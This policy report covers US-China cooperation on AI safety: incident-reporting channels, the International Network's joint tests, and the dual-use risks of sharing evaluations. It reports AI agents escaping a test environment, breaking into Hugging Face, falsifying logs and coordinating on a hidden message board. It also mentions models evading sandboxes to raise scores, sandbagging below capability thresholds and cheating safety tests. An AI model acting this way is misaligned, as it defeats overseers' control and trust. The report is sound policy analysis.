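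American companies have no federal duty to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, as Lee and Hedlin point out in a commentary published by Delo. Some states have passed reporting laws, but a state office that receives a report would still have to pass it to Washington. Bills to create a national duty have stalled in Congress. A narrower Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. The September accord between the White House and leading AI companies commits the companies to find and fix safety problems, but it doesn't require them to notify a regulator and sets no deadline. The Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report breaches and hacks, but it isn't a regulator either.

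China has more law on incident reporting than the United States. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of it as of January 2025, and suggests that Americans could learn from how the schemes have worked in practice. But much of Chinese AI regulation concerns content, so many of the reports are probably about forbidden text. The chatbot rules also cover only public services, so a developer whose agent escaped during training might have no duty under them to tell anyone, although the cybersecurity authorities would presumably want to know.

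Open-weight models leave a gap in incident reporting in both countries. If someone in a third country runs a Chinese model and loses control of it, the Chinese developer may learn of the incident from the news.

### What the American agencies count as an incident

On 16 October 2026 the US institute, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test powerful AI agents. It is useful for an incident channel mainly because it contains a definition.

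In an *SI control incident*, one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and those actions compromise the rules, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. A *near-miss* is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

Under the definition, an agent can cause a control incident by making payments, contacting outsiders or moving machinery without permission, even if there is no outside victim or computer break-in. The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target, though a single event can be both.

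The word "uninstructed" greatly narrows the definition. If a criminal hijacks an agent by planting hidden instructions, the agencies treat its actions as instructed and look elsewhere for the main cause. A gang that tells a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital hasn't caused a control incident under this definition. Bessent's main worry in May was non-state actors with advanced models, so a channel built on this definition would leave out much of what he wanted to discuss.

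Other definitions are narrower. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes loss of control as a failure of human oversight with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Companies would report far more events under the agencies' definition, which makes it better for learning from incidents domestically, but not every unauthorized payment needs to be reported to Beijing.

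The last three practices concern reporting. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want developers to notify the owners of any compromised systems, including those an AI agent only passed through to reach another target. After meeting their legal duties, developers should voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and an NSA center. These reports should explain what the agents did without permission and why, as well as which systems they got into.

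So CAISSI already has a role in the second step, although companies can ignore it. NIST is also planning broader guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* mentions a possible separate part on misuse and malfunctions, and a community of practitioners to exchange lessons. The plans follow a May workshop with more than 400 participants, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

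### How bad is bad enough?

The agencies tell companies to score the severity of incidents but list severity scores among their areas for future work. A bilateral channel would need a common scale sooner, and the institutes are well suited to write one. They could borrow two criteria from Japan AISI's incident response framework: how well responders can see what a system is doing and how well they can contain it. An agent that is still running and that nobody can monitor warrants a quick call, even if it has done little damage so far.

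The experts who spoke to VOA would set different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents and unexpected behavior during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She says both leaders should hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

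With Triolo's trigger, officials would use the line fairly often and get used to it, but they might learn to ignore it. Chan's trigger would reserve the line for emergencies, when the people using it would have had no practice. The governments could reasonably use both, sending routine written notices about lesser incidents and calling about anything on Sisson's list.

Triolo says each government would first need to require its major companies to report serious incidents. The channel would probably also need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. CAISI seems the likely choice for the United States. CnAISDA couldn't fill this role alone because it has no known testers, so Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT would have to supply the Chinese staff. Lee and Hedlin propose that the CAC set the reporting rules while technical bodies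 develop and validate the assessments.

Keeping one expert on duty around the clock takes at least five people, since a week has 168 hours and staff need leave. That is a lot for a small institute. It would be cheaper to have an office that is already open at night receive the messages and to keep a few testers on call. The testers would read the first report, ask the company what the agent could still reach, and advise the official in charge on whether to wait for more evidence. They wouldn't decide whether to notify the other country, because notifying a rival government is a political decision.

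### Hugging Face as a test case

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to the Reuters account that VOA cites. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* give most of the early dates:

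| Date in 2026 | What came out | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 16 July | An intruder had got into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, then law enforcement |
| 16 July | The intruder was an AI agent of unknown origin | The public, including OpenAI |
| 19 July | A break-in on OpenAI's internal systems was connected with its own tests | OpenAI |
| 20 July | The Hugging Face breach was part of the same incident | OpenAI, and Hugging Face within about a day |
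| 21 July | OpenAI's models were responsible | The public |
| 27 to 30 July | Hugging Face had a detailed reconstruction, with corrections | The public |
| 5 August | The agents had used a secret message board | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside researchers had finished their full reports | The public |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the breach, apparently unaware that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI found out four days later, when it asked for help revoking some stolen credentials and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them.

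If the agents had broken into a similar company in China, that company might have detected them within days, and the Chinese government could have used a channel to ask Washington whether an American system was responsible. Nobody knew until 20 July, about nine days after the attack began, so Washington couldn't have confirmed it or sent a notice naming OpenAI before then. Washington would also have depended on OpenAI to tell it, since no federal law required a report and the October practices didn't exist yet.

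Whether the incident would have qualified depends on the threshold. It fits the agencies' definition of a control incident and matches Triolo's trigger almost exactly, but it probably wouldn't meet Chan's threshold unless it had caused serious damage. So a similar incident in China could well have produced a notice, though a late one, if the threshold were low, and possibly no notice if it were high.

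The existing military link would have been too slow to help much. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model. If the victim had been Chinese and its government had requested a call as soon as the attack was detected, the call would have gone through at about the time the attack ended. A faster line would have let American officials start questioning their laboratories two days earlier.

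The first accounts were also incomplete. Hugging Face first reported access to limited internal data and credentials, then added findings about customer content, and later corrected its account of how long the attack lasted and what role third parties played, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI (2026) brought in the security company CrowdStrike and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to check its understanding of what the models had done. The resulting 91-page analysis appeared more than six weeks after the attack and covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two governments that expected a complete first notice would wait far too long, so the format needs room for guesses and corrections.

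### Secrets, disbelief and silence

An incident notice can reveal what a new model can do, or point a rival to an unpatched software flaw. Triolo thinks a channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasted would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A company might also tell CAISI less if it expected the details to reach Beijing.

Officials can limit what they reveal by keeping the notice much shorter than the company's report. In a case like the one above, an American official might write that an AI agent under test at an American company had entered a particular Chinese system without being instructed to, that the company had stopped it, and that another message would follow within a day. The system's owner could then start looking for damage, and the message would not reveal how the agent got in. If the flaw the agent used had not been fixed,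 officials would still have to choose between protecting the victim and keeping the flaw secret, whatever the notice's format.

A harder problem is that the government receiving a notice may not believe it. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an agent in its sensitive infrastructure was not part of a deliberate attack. The key claim in a notice would be that the agent acted without instructions. The receiving government can't check that claim, and a government that had ordered an attack could send the same message. Al-Sayed adds that some civilian and military systems are entangled, so an agent could stray into nuclear command networks. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests that America might answer some non-nuclear strategic attacks with nuclear weapons.

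Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said on the day of OpenAI's announcement that he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent". A Chinese ministry would be less willing to believe that of an American company. But it might not find the story absurd, because TC260's latest framework describes models that break out of isolation to raise a test score. Chinese testers could judge whether the reported behavior was plausible for such a model, especially if they had compared methods with the Americans before. Evidence from the company's logs would help more. Under the October practices, developers should keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs, and a company could share part of them with an outside reviewer accepted by both governments. But that review would take days or weeks, and the most dangerous decisions might come in the first few hours.

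Either government could also stay silent about an incident. War on the Rocks describes the channel as a *confidence-building measure*, a voluntary step to reduce misunderstanding, with no means of verification or enforcement. States can easily drop such measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. Companies can stay silent too, and Al-Sayed considers a channel modeled on the nuclear ones pointless unless companies are regulated and held accountable.

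That goes a little too far, since a victim's government can ask a question without any new law in the other country. Silence is also risky when there is a victim. Hugging Face made its breach public within five days of the attack, and a government that had known the culprit and kept quiet would have looked guilty. Governments are more tempted to stay silent about near-misses and accidents inside a laboratory, which nobody abroad would otherwise discover. Engineers could learn most from these cases, but the two governments will probably share few of them at first.

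If the institutes used the channel regularly, each would more easily notice when the other went silent. The nuclear centers send routine notifications, so their staff don't have to learn the system in a crisis, and Godek and Elmgren similarly argue for holding AI risk talks before an emergency. The institutes could begin with a drill about an invented incident. The Americans would send a deliberately incomplete first notice, and the Chinese testers would have an hour to say what they would ask next.

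## What could exchanges through a network or consortium achieve?

American and Chinese testers could also meet in a larger group, where the Chinese team is one of several participants and no American official has to defend a special arrangement with Beijing. The possible settings are the International Network of institutes, the US institute's own consortium, unofficial meetings of scientists, and an organization that China founded in July 2026. American and Chinese government testers are not yet working on the same model in any of these settings.

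### The International Network

Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the network first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The US institute was its first chair. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* describes the launch as a technical working meeting on AI-generated media, model testing and risk assessment. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated media.

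China had no institute at the time, and DigiChina considered this at least part of the reason for its absence. That can't be the whole explanation now, because CnAISDA has existed since February 2025 and the Network still has the same ten members. Before the meeting, Raimondo spoke of "close, thoughtful coordination with our allies and like-minded partners", as quoted in BABL AI's *U.S. to Host Inaugural International AI Safety Institutes Meeting*. So the organizers probably preferred friendly countries, although they let scientists from other governments attend. China may also never have asked to join.

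### Three joint tests

The Network has published three joint tests:

| Exercise | Leaders | What the testers examined |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | One open-weight model's arithmetic, reading and languages |
| Languages, early 2025 | Singapore | Whether two open-weight models stay safe in ten languages |
| Agents, mid-2025 | Singapore and Britain | Fraud, leaks of private data, and cyberattacks |

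For the pilot, the three leaders each ran the same two public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta. They knew strong models had nearly mastered these tests, but they wanted to practice working together, not to learn about Llama. On a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama scored 96.4 percent in the American run, 94.8 in the British and 89.9 in the Singaporean. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and traced the difference to limits on the length of the model's answers and to the software that extracted each final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

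On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the American team measured a score of 82.7 and the British team 73.3, though neither had made a mistake. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions.

Three friendly institutes, whose experts met every week, still needed each other's code and transcripts to explain a gap of about six points. American and Chinese teams would need at least as much access. A Chinese observer who received only the final scores wouldn't learn much from them.

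The second exercise was closer to real safety testing. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, then had a third model and human reviewers grade the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages, but within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. In Mandarin and several other languages, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. The results come from a single run per language, so small differences don't mean much.

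In the third exercise, the models acted as agents with simulated tools, such as email and banking. Each agent was given 156 tasks per language in the part on fraud and leaks. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but came with a hidden instruction from an attacker or with private data that the agent should have left out. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model passed 33 to 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one 14 to 35 percent. An agent could also fail by refusing an innocent task or using a tool wrongly, so the pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were.

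The two models that graded the agents were usually more lenient than human graders, but both were stricter in Mandarin. Chinese testers might have been able to tell whether the translation, the graders or the models caused this. But no Chinese institute took part in either exercise, and Australia independently checked the Mandarin results in the second.

The US institute isn't among the named participants in the second and third exercises either. A Chinese team that had joined them would have worked with British and Singaporean testers, but apparently not with Americans. For now, the joint tests are a better way for Chinese testers to build ties with Britain or Singapore than with the United States.

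A Chinese team might also find its role disappointing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined each member's role in the three exercises and found that the leaders always ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks and graded answers in Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model. There is no record that Canada, a much richer country, ran one either, so money can't be the only reason. It is unclear from the published reports whether the two countries chose these roles. China has several laboratories that can run models, and it would presumably want to do more than check Mandarin translations.

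### What the Network does now

In December 2025 the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the US institute had a few months earlier. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice. It advises independent evaluators on how to choose tests, make results comparable and find out what a model can do at its best. Canada's institute published a companion piece on what evaluators should disclose. The piece recommends openness about methods but advises withholding, for example, test questions on biological weapons and details of successful jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best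 practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes both documents but does not mention China, and neither does the British announcement of the new name. The Network has no published policy on Chinese participation.

Anyone in Shanghai can already read the guide. As a member, a Chinese institute would also learn the arguments behind it and have a chance to influence the next guide, which is to pay particular attention to AI agents.

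*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed a way to include China without making it a full member. Core members would vote and see everything the Network shares. Associate countries would join working groups and see selected material. Observers could be institutions or individuals who help with particular projects. China could be an associate, or the members could invite Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT or a few well-known scientists as observers. The British government similarly invited Chinese officials to some meetings at Bletchley but not others.

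Adan, Guest and Araujo would try this first in working groups with a fixed task and an end date. If the cooperation went badly, it would end with the project. For example, the members could form a group to find out why the graders were so strict in Mandarin. The work would need Chinese speakers and an open-weight model, but no secret information.

### What to share with a wider circle

The British and American institutes have more to share than the other members, because the leading Western developers are mostly in their countries. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the two institutes first ask whether sharing a piece of information would build trust, agreement or ability among the members. If it would, they would then ask whether it contains a company's secrets, and whether a leak could help someone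 build more capable AI or threaten national security.

If the answer to both of these questions is no, the institutes share the information. If either answer is unclear, they decide case by case. If either is yes, they keep the information from the Network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. Thurnherr had the present ten members in mind, so the last column below is a judgment about what would change if Chinese testers joined:

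| Decision | Examples | With Chinese testers in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons in running an institute, testing standards, test software, definitions of an incident | Little change, since much of it is public |
| Decide case by case | Early research, forecasts, detailed test methods, results for released models | Members would hold back more |
| Don't share for now | Results and access before release, model weights, reports of break-ins at AI companies | No change, because the Network wouldn't get these anyway |

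One reason for caution is that developers may stop cooperating if they expect their test results to reach ten governments. Thurnherr adds that this would matter less if the institutes could compel companies to share.

The other reason is leaks. Suppose each member has a probability *p* of leaking a given document, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* members leaks it is

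1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2 percent, the risk of a leak is about 4 percent for two members, 18 percent for ten and 20 percent for eleven. These numbers are invented, but in this example an eleventh member as careful as the others adds little risk. The objection to China is therefore mainly about who would receive the information, rather than the size of the group. American officials worry about leaks partly because the information might reach China, and a Chinese member would receive it without any leak.

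Thurnherr also warns against too much sharing among institutes in friendly countries, because if they all use the same methods, they may all miss the same problem. Chinese testers developed many of their methods separately, so they might notice something that the ten members had overlooked.

### The US institute's consortium

In February 2024, the US institute launched its own consortium with more than 200 companies, universities and other organizations, mostly domestic. Applicants told NIST what expertise, data or tools they could offer, then signed a *cooperative research and development agreement*, a standard contract that lets a federal laboratory work with an outside body without paying it. Members formed working groups on subjects such as red teaming and evaluating dangerous capabilities, and contributed advice and research for voluntary guidance. Membership did not entitle them to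 see competitors' unreleased models.

A Chinese institution would have trouble joining the consortium. American law requires federal laboratories to give preference to businesses located in the United States when they sign such agreements. If a foreign government or company controls the applicant, the laboratory must also consider whether that government lets Americans sign similar agreements. These rules don't bar a Chinese state laboratory, but someone at NIST would have to defend admitting one, and BAAI's place on the Entity List would make it an especially poor candidate. American developers might also say less at meetings that a Chinese laboratory attended.

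NIST often publishes draft guidance for public comment, so a Chinese laboratory can take part more easily by sending comments, without joining a network or consortium. If Shanghai AI Laboratory found a flaw in a recommended test, NIST could fix it without meeting anyone from Shanghai. The exchange would be very limited, but hardly anyone could object to it.

### Meetings of scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are *Track 2* talks, meaning the participants are experts who don't represent their governments. CnAISDA's Andrew Yao started them in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin. Five meetings have taken place, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

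The Beijing meeting in March 2024 produced the most concrete statement. The scientists proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about its ability to do these things. In Venice that September, they called on governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and called for research on how to verify safety claims across borders.

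Eleven months after the Beijing meeting, CnAISDA's founders also called for scientific agreement on red lines. Yao was involved in both, so the dialogues probably had some influence on the founders' call. Similar contacts had already helped make the subject respectable in China. Probably no other indirect route has achieved as much.

The scientists can also speak more freely than officials and keep meeting when official talks lapse. But they can't promise access to a model, and a statement that an AI must not copy itself doesn't include a method for testing whether it can. The US institute could send a tester to listen, or suggest a technical question for the next meeting, with little political risk.

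### China's own organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai and independent of the United Nations. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Eight more joined soon afterward, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work. SESEC reported in August that WAICO had not yet settled its leadership or governance.

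The agreement's stated aim is AI that is safe, fair and beneficial. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi Jinping presented the organization as an answer to the call of the Global South. Its members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, and most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The United States didn't sign. Kenya appears to be the only founder that also belongs to the International Network, judging by the list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*.

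Geopolitechs predicted that WAICO would displace CnAISDA as China's voice abroad, and in general diplomacy that could still happen. WAICO has a treaty, a headquarters and 37 member countries, so it will get far more attention from Chinese leaders than CnAISDA, a network with no known staff.

WAICO is less likely to take over technical contacts. It has to represent all its members, while CnAISDA claims to represent China in dealings with other institutes. An American tester with a question about a Chinese model would still have to ask CnAISDA or one of the Chinese laboratories. This would change if WAICO set up a testing program and used Shanghai AI Laboratory to run it, but it has announced no such plan.

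The US is unlikely to join the organization, because China leads it and Trump opposes "globalist regulation." Kenya could in principle carry ideas between the two groups. Singapore looks like a better intermediary, because its institute has run models in all three joint tests and has worked with BAAI on red teaming.

### Writing standards together

Standards are the subject on which American and Chinese experts already meet most routinely. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, compares three groups that could write standards for frontier AI and rates how quickly each could react, how widely others would accept its work, and how much it would know:

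| Group | Speed of reaction | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and its partners from the Seoul summit | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with those partners | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying what happens inside a model |

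The ratings are one researcher's judgment, but the reasons for them are plausible. Like-minded countries can agree on how much risk to accept, while rivals will find it easier to agree on what to do after an accident. The American and Chinese governments have since agreed to open an incident channel, which supports the example given for their group.

Fort also considers who should take part. Other countries could mediate, but China might not want to join a group made up mostly of countries friendly to the US. In that case, the US institute and one Chinese body could work together without other countries. Fort wrote before CnAISDA existed and named CAICT and BAAI as the nearest Chinese equivalents.

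Working through the ISO and IEC committee would avoid the question of whom to invite, because both countries take part in the two organizations' work. The committee had 39 participating members in 2024. The institutes could help by advising their national delegations. But the committee works slowly and usually revises a standard every five years, so a test for AI agents could be useless long before it is revised.

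### A bigger table or a franker conversation

The routes compare roughly as follows. These ratings are a judgment too, and they assume that the members of the Network would admit Chinese observers:

| Route | Political cost in Washington | What participants could discuss | Technical depth | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange | High | Whatever both governments permit | Potentially high | Fast once approved, but easy to suspend |
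| International Network | Medium | Methods and released models | Medium | Months for each project |
| US consortium | High | Draft guidance | Medium | Slow for a Chinese applicant |
| Scientists' dialogues | Low | Research and general proposals | High on research, with no model tests | About one meeting a year |
| WAICO | Very high if the United States joined | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Still getting organized |
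| ISO and IEC committee | Low | Public standards | Low to medium | Years |

Supporters of the group approach can argue that it makes Chinese participation easier for everyone to accept. Britain or Singapore could send the invitation, and an American tester could attend without the US government having to announce a new policy toward China. If relations between the US and China worsened, the other members could keep the project going.

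This argument works better for Washington than for Beijing. Chinese experts want reciprocity, and an observer would have little of it among ten countries that have already written the rules. The experts would probably want to help choose the tests and run some of them. If the members offered only translation work, CnAISDA might reasonably prefer a smaller meeting with the Americans.

The objection to the group approach is that people say less when more people are listening. The institutes' record supports this. Their ten-member network has mostly tested public models with public questions, and Vij and colleagues didn't even reveal which of their two models got which score. The British and American institutes did their more sensitive work as a pair, including testing a model before its release and assessing Kimi K3's ability to attack software.

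But that record also weakens the case for keeping China out of the joint tests. If the ten members already keep their most sensitive work out of the Network, a Chinese observer in one working group would make them only slightly less candid. The observer would see some unfinished methods and hear some arguments about grading. The members could continue to discuss anything more sensitive in pairs.

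The more immediate obstacle to an exchange between Americans and Chinese is that the US institute would have to return to the joint tests. Singapore could make that easier by proposing a small project on one American and one Chinese open-weight model, with teams from both countries each running both models. An urgent warning about a new model would still have to go directly from one side to the other, because a group that needs months to agree on a test could not act in time if the weights were due to be released in four days.

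## What are the dangers of sharing AI safety work with China?

An American tester who warns a Chinese colleague about a dangerous model may also have to explain how the test worked, and a good test of hacking skill can also be used to practice hacking. Such knowledge is *dual use*, meaning it can make AI safer but also more capable or more dangerous. The risk depends on what the two sides share. Sharing a definition of an AI incident reveals almost nothing, whereas sharing a full set of cyber tests with its scoring software reveals a good deal.

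In its January 2025 commentary, RAND urges caution but favors some contact. Safer Chinese AI might make the United States safer, but technical help could also strengthen a competitor. RAND considers it a "safer bet" to avoid technical matters and discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting.

### How safety work can improve a model's abilities

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* is the plainest example of dual use. People look at pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and in the standard version the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

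P = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores two points more than B, for example, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 88 percent of the time. The developer then trains the original model to write answers with high scores.

A developer can use the same training formula and software to make a model refuse to give bomb recipes or avoid criticizing the Communist Party, depending on which answers human raters mark down. RAND is concerned that an American who improves the method also improves it for Chinese censors.

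The method also tends to make models more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) mentions it as a safety technique that can also improve performance, citing a 2023 paper by a team at Peking University, one of CnAISDA's founding members. So the example is sound, but Americans can no longer keep the method secret from China.

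Cyber evaluations are a more current worry. A typical one consists of a computer system with a known flaw, an instruction to break in, and a program that checks whether the model succeeded. A developer who wants to train a model to hack better needs the same three things. The model attempts each task thousands of times, the program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. With only a few dozen tasks, the model might memorize the answers, so software that produces and scores new tasks would be more useful than any particular list of tasks.

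Even without the tasks, a reliable way to measure a dangerous ability gives someone who wants that ability a target. Bucknall and colleagues also worry about *elicitation*, the techniques testers use to find out the most a model can do. To find the worst a model can do, testers have to learn how to make it perform better, and developers can use what they learn. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products.

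RAND's last example is *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model to judge whether it is safe for its intended use. In a few cases, discoveries in this field have inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems that made them more efficient but no safer. RAND doesn't name the cases, but one could arise as follows. Most language models compare each word with all the words before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Suppose researchers find that a model uses most of these comparisons for one simple job, such as looking up what followed a phrase the last time it appeared. An engineer could then design a part that does only that job, with less computation. Greater efficiency would be especially useful to Chinese developers because export controls limit their computing power.

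These examples call for different amounts of caution. The cyber tests are the clearest danger, since the same files serve both purposes. There is little left to protect in human feedback. Interpretability is harder to judge, because nobody can tell in advance which finding will lead to a cheaper design, and the same research might one day show when a model is deceiving its testers. Keeping the whole field secret would sacrifice too much to prevent the occasional leak of such a finding.

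### Safer systems and bolder use

A different objection is that safety work can increase danger even when it doesn't make a model more capable. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to "drive faster and more dangerously".

Foreign help that makes a military AI system safer could still increase the danger if it leads an army to use the system much more often. Suppose an army uses a system 1,000 times a year, and it fails dangerously once in every 1,000 uses, or about once a year. Foreign help then halves the failure rate. If the army uses the system as often as before, it can expect one dangerous failure every two years. But if officers now trust the system and use it five times as often, they can expect two or three a year.

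RAND describes several ways that sharing AI safety work with China could hurt the United States. China could become a stronger competitor because its AI works better. Its military might adopt systems that are somewhat safer but still unreliable, and one of them might start a crisis. Civilian systems might also spread into important parts of the economy and cause an accident with effects beyond China's borders.

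This objection assumes that unreliability now holds Chinese users back. If the Chinese military would adopt a system anyway, perhaps because it believed the Americans were about to adopt theirs, a lower failure rate would be good for everyone. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, but they can take the objection into account when choosing what to share. A method that fixes a fault may encourage bolder use, while news of a fault should make users more cautious. For example, an official who learns that models can cheat on safety tests has a new reason to hesitate before putting one in charge of anything important.

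### Spies, thresholds and copied answers

Intelligence services can use meetings between experts to gather information. A participant could ask questions on behalf of someone else, or notice which subjects the other side avoids. Bucknall and colleagues add risks that are more technical. A partner might hide a *backdoor* (a secret way in) in software the two sides develop together, or misuse computers the other side lends for joint research. An inspector who visits a data center to count chips could also learn how its owner guards it.

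Chinese hacking makes cybersecurity an especially sensitive subject for Americans, and Asia Society also points to their long-standing complaints about stolen intellectual property. American officials will therefore ask whether a visiting Chinese expert on cyber tests might pass the knowledge on to people who carry out cyberattacks, which the expert might be forced to do.

Sharing *thresholds* carries its own risk. A threshold is the level of ability at which a model triggers a government review or some other precaution. Suppose American officials review any model that can exploit 20 of 41 test flaws. A developer who knew the number could train a model to stop at 19, or to hide some of its skill during the test. A foreign intelligence service could also learn from the choice of flaws which attacks the Americans take most seriously, which is partly why Washington classified its new cyber thresholds.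 But a company can hardly respect a limit it doesn't know about, so complete secrecy defeats part of the thresholds' purpose. The two sides could compare broad levels, such as "finds known flaws" and "breaks into defended networks without help", and keep the exact tests and numbers to themselves.

The most bitter dispute is about *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. The new model gains some of the stronger one's abilities at much lower cost, without the developer needing the stronger model's weights. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) describes this as a common technique that causes trouble when done without permission. The American government has accused half a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba's AI unit, of "industrial scale" distillation of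 leading American models. The Chinese government says the accusations are unfounded.

A record of a safety test contains the model's outputs, which a developer could use to train another model. If an American model breaks into a simulated company network, for example, the record includes every step of the attack, and another model could be trained to imitate it. A few hundred records wouldn't be enough to copy a general-purpose model, but they might be enough to teach a narrow skill. A list of scores would be almost useless for training. Giving the Chinese institute's staff a login to an American model would be riskier than sharing records or scores, because they could choose their own questions, though the developer could limit the number of questions and log them.

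The institutes would do better to leave the argument over distillation to the trade negotiators. The Straits Times notes that the two countries would first have to agree on which activities are improper, and then on how to gather evidence and confirm that copying took place. That work would need technical skill, but giving it to the institutes' testers would turn the safety exchange into an investigation of the Chinese companies whose cooperation the exchange depends on.

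Finally, an exchange could be one-sided, with American engineers describing their unpublished methods in detail while the Chinese delegates repeat what is already on their websites. The Associated Press' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* quotes Trump's adviser David Sacks making a related complaint about promises to slow down. He suggested that America could at least check on the Soviet Union, but that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

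His point applies better to promises about the pace of development than to test results, which Americans can check for themselves if the model is open-weight. Chinese companies have also disclosed more about many of their best models than American companies have, because they published the weights. Americans probably have more to lose by sharing methods. The usual remedy is to exchange small things of equal value at the same time, and to stop if one side sends nothing useful.

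### Partners on a blacklist

Some Chinese safety researchers work at institutions that the American government has sanctioned. The most important is BAAI, the Beijing academy on the Entity List. Americans can still talk to BAAI, but the listing broadly means that they need a license to send it goods, software or technology that the export rules cover. Those rules mostly don't cover published research, so an American scientist can discuss a published paper with someone from BAAI. They might cover unpublished test software or detailed technical advice, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise against sharing either.

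Universities' own rules also make researchers cautious. Bucknall and colleagues report that academics who work with partners in rival countries may have to check them against sanctions lists and look into their military links. BAAI would turn up in the sanctions check. A scientist who could choose another partner would usually do so, even if the planned work was legal.

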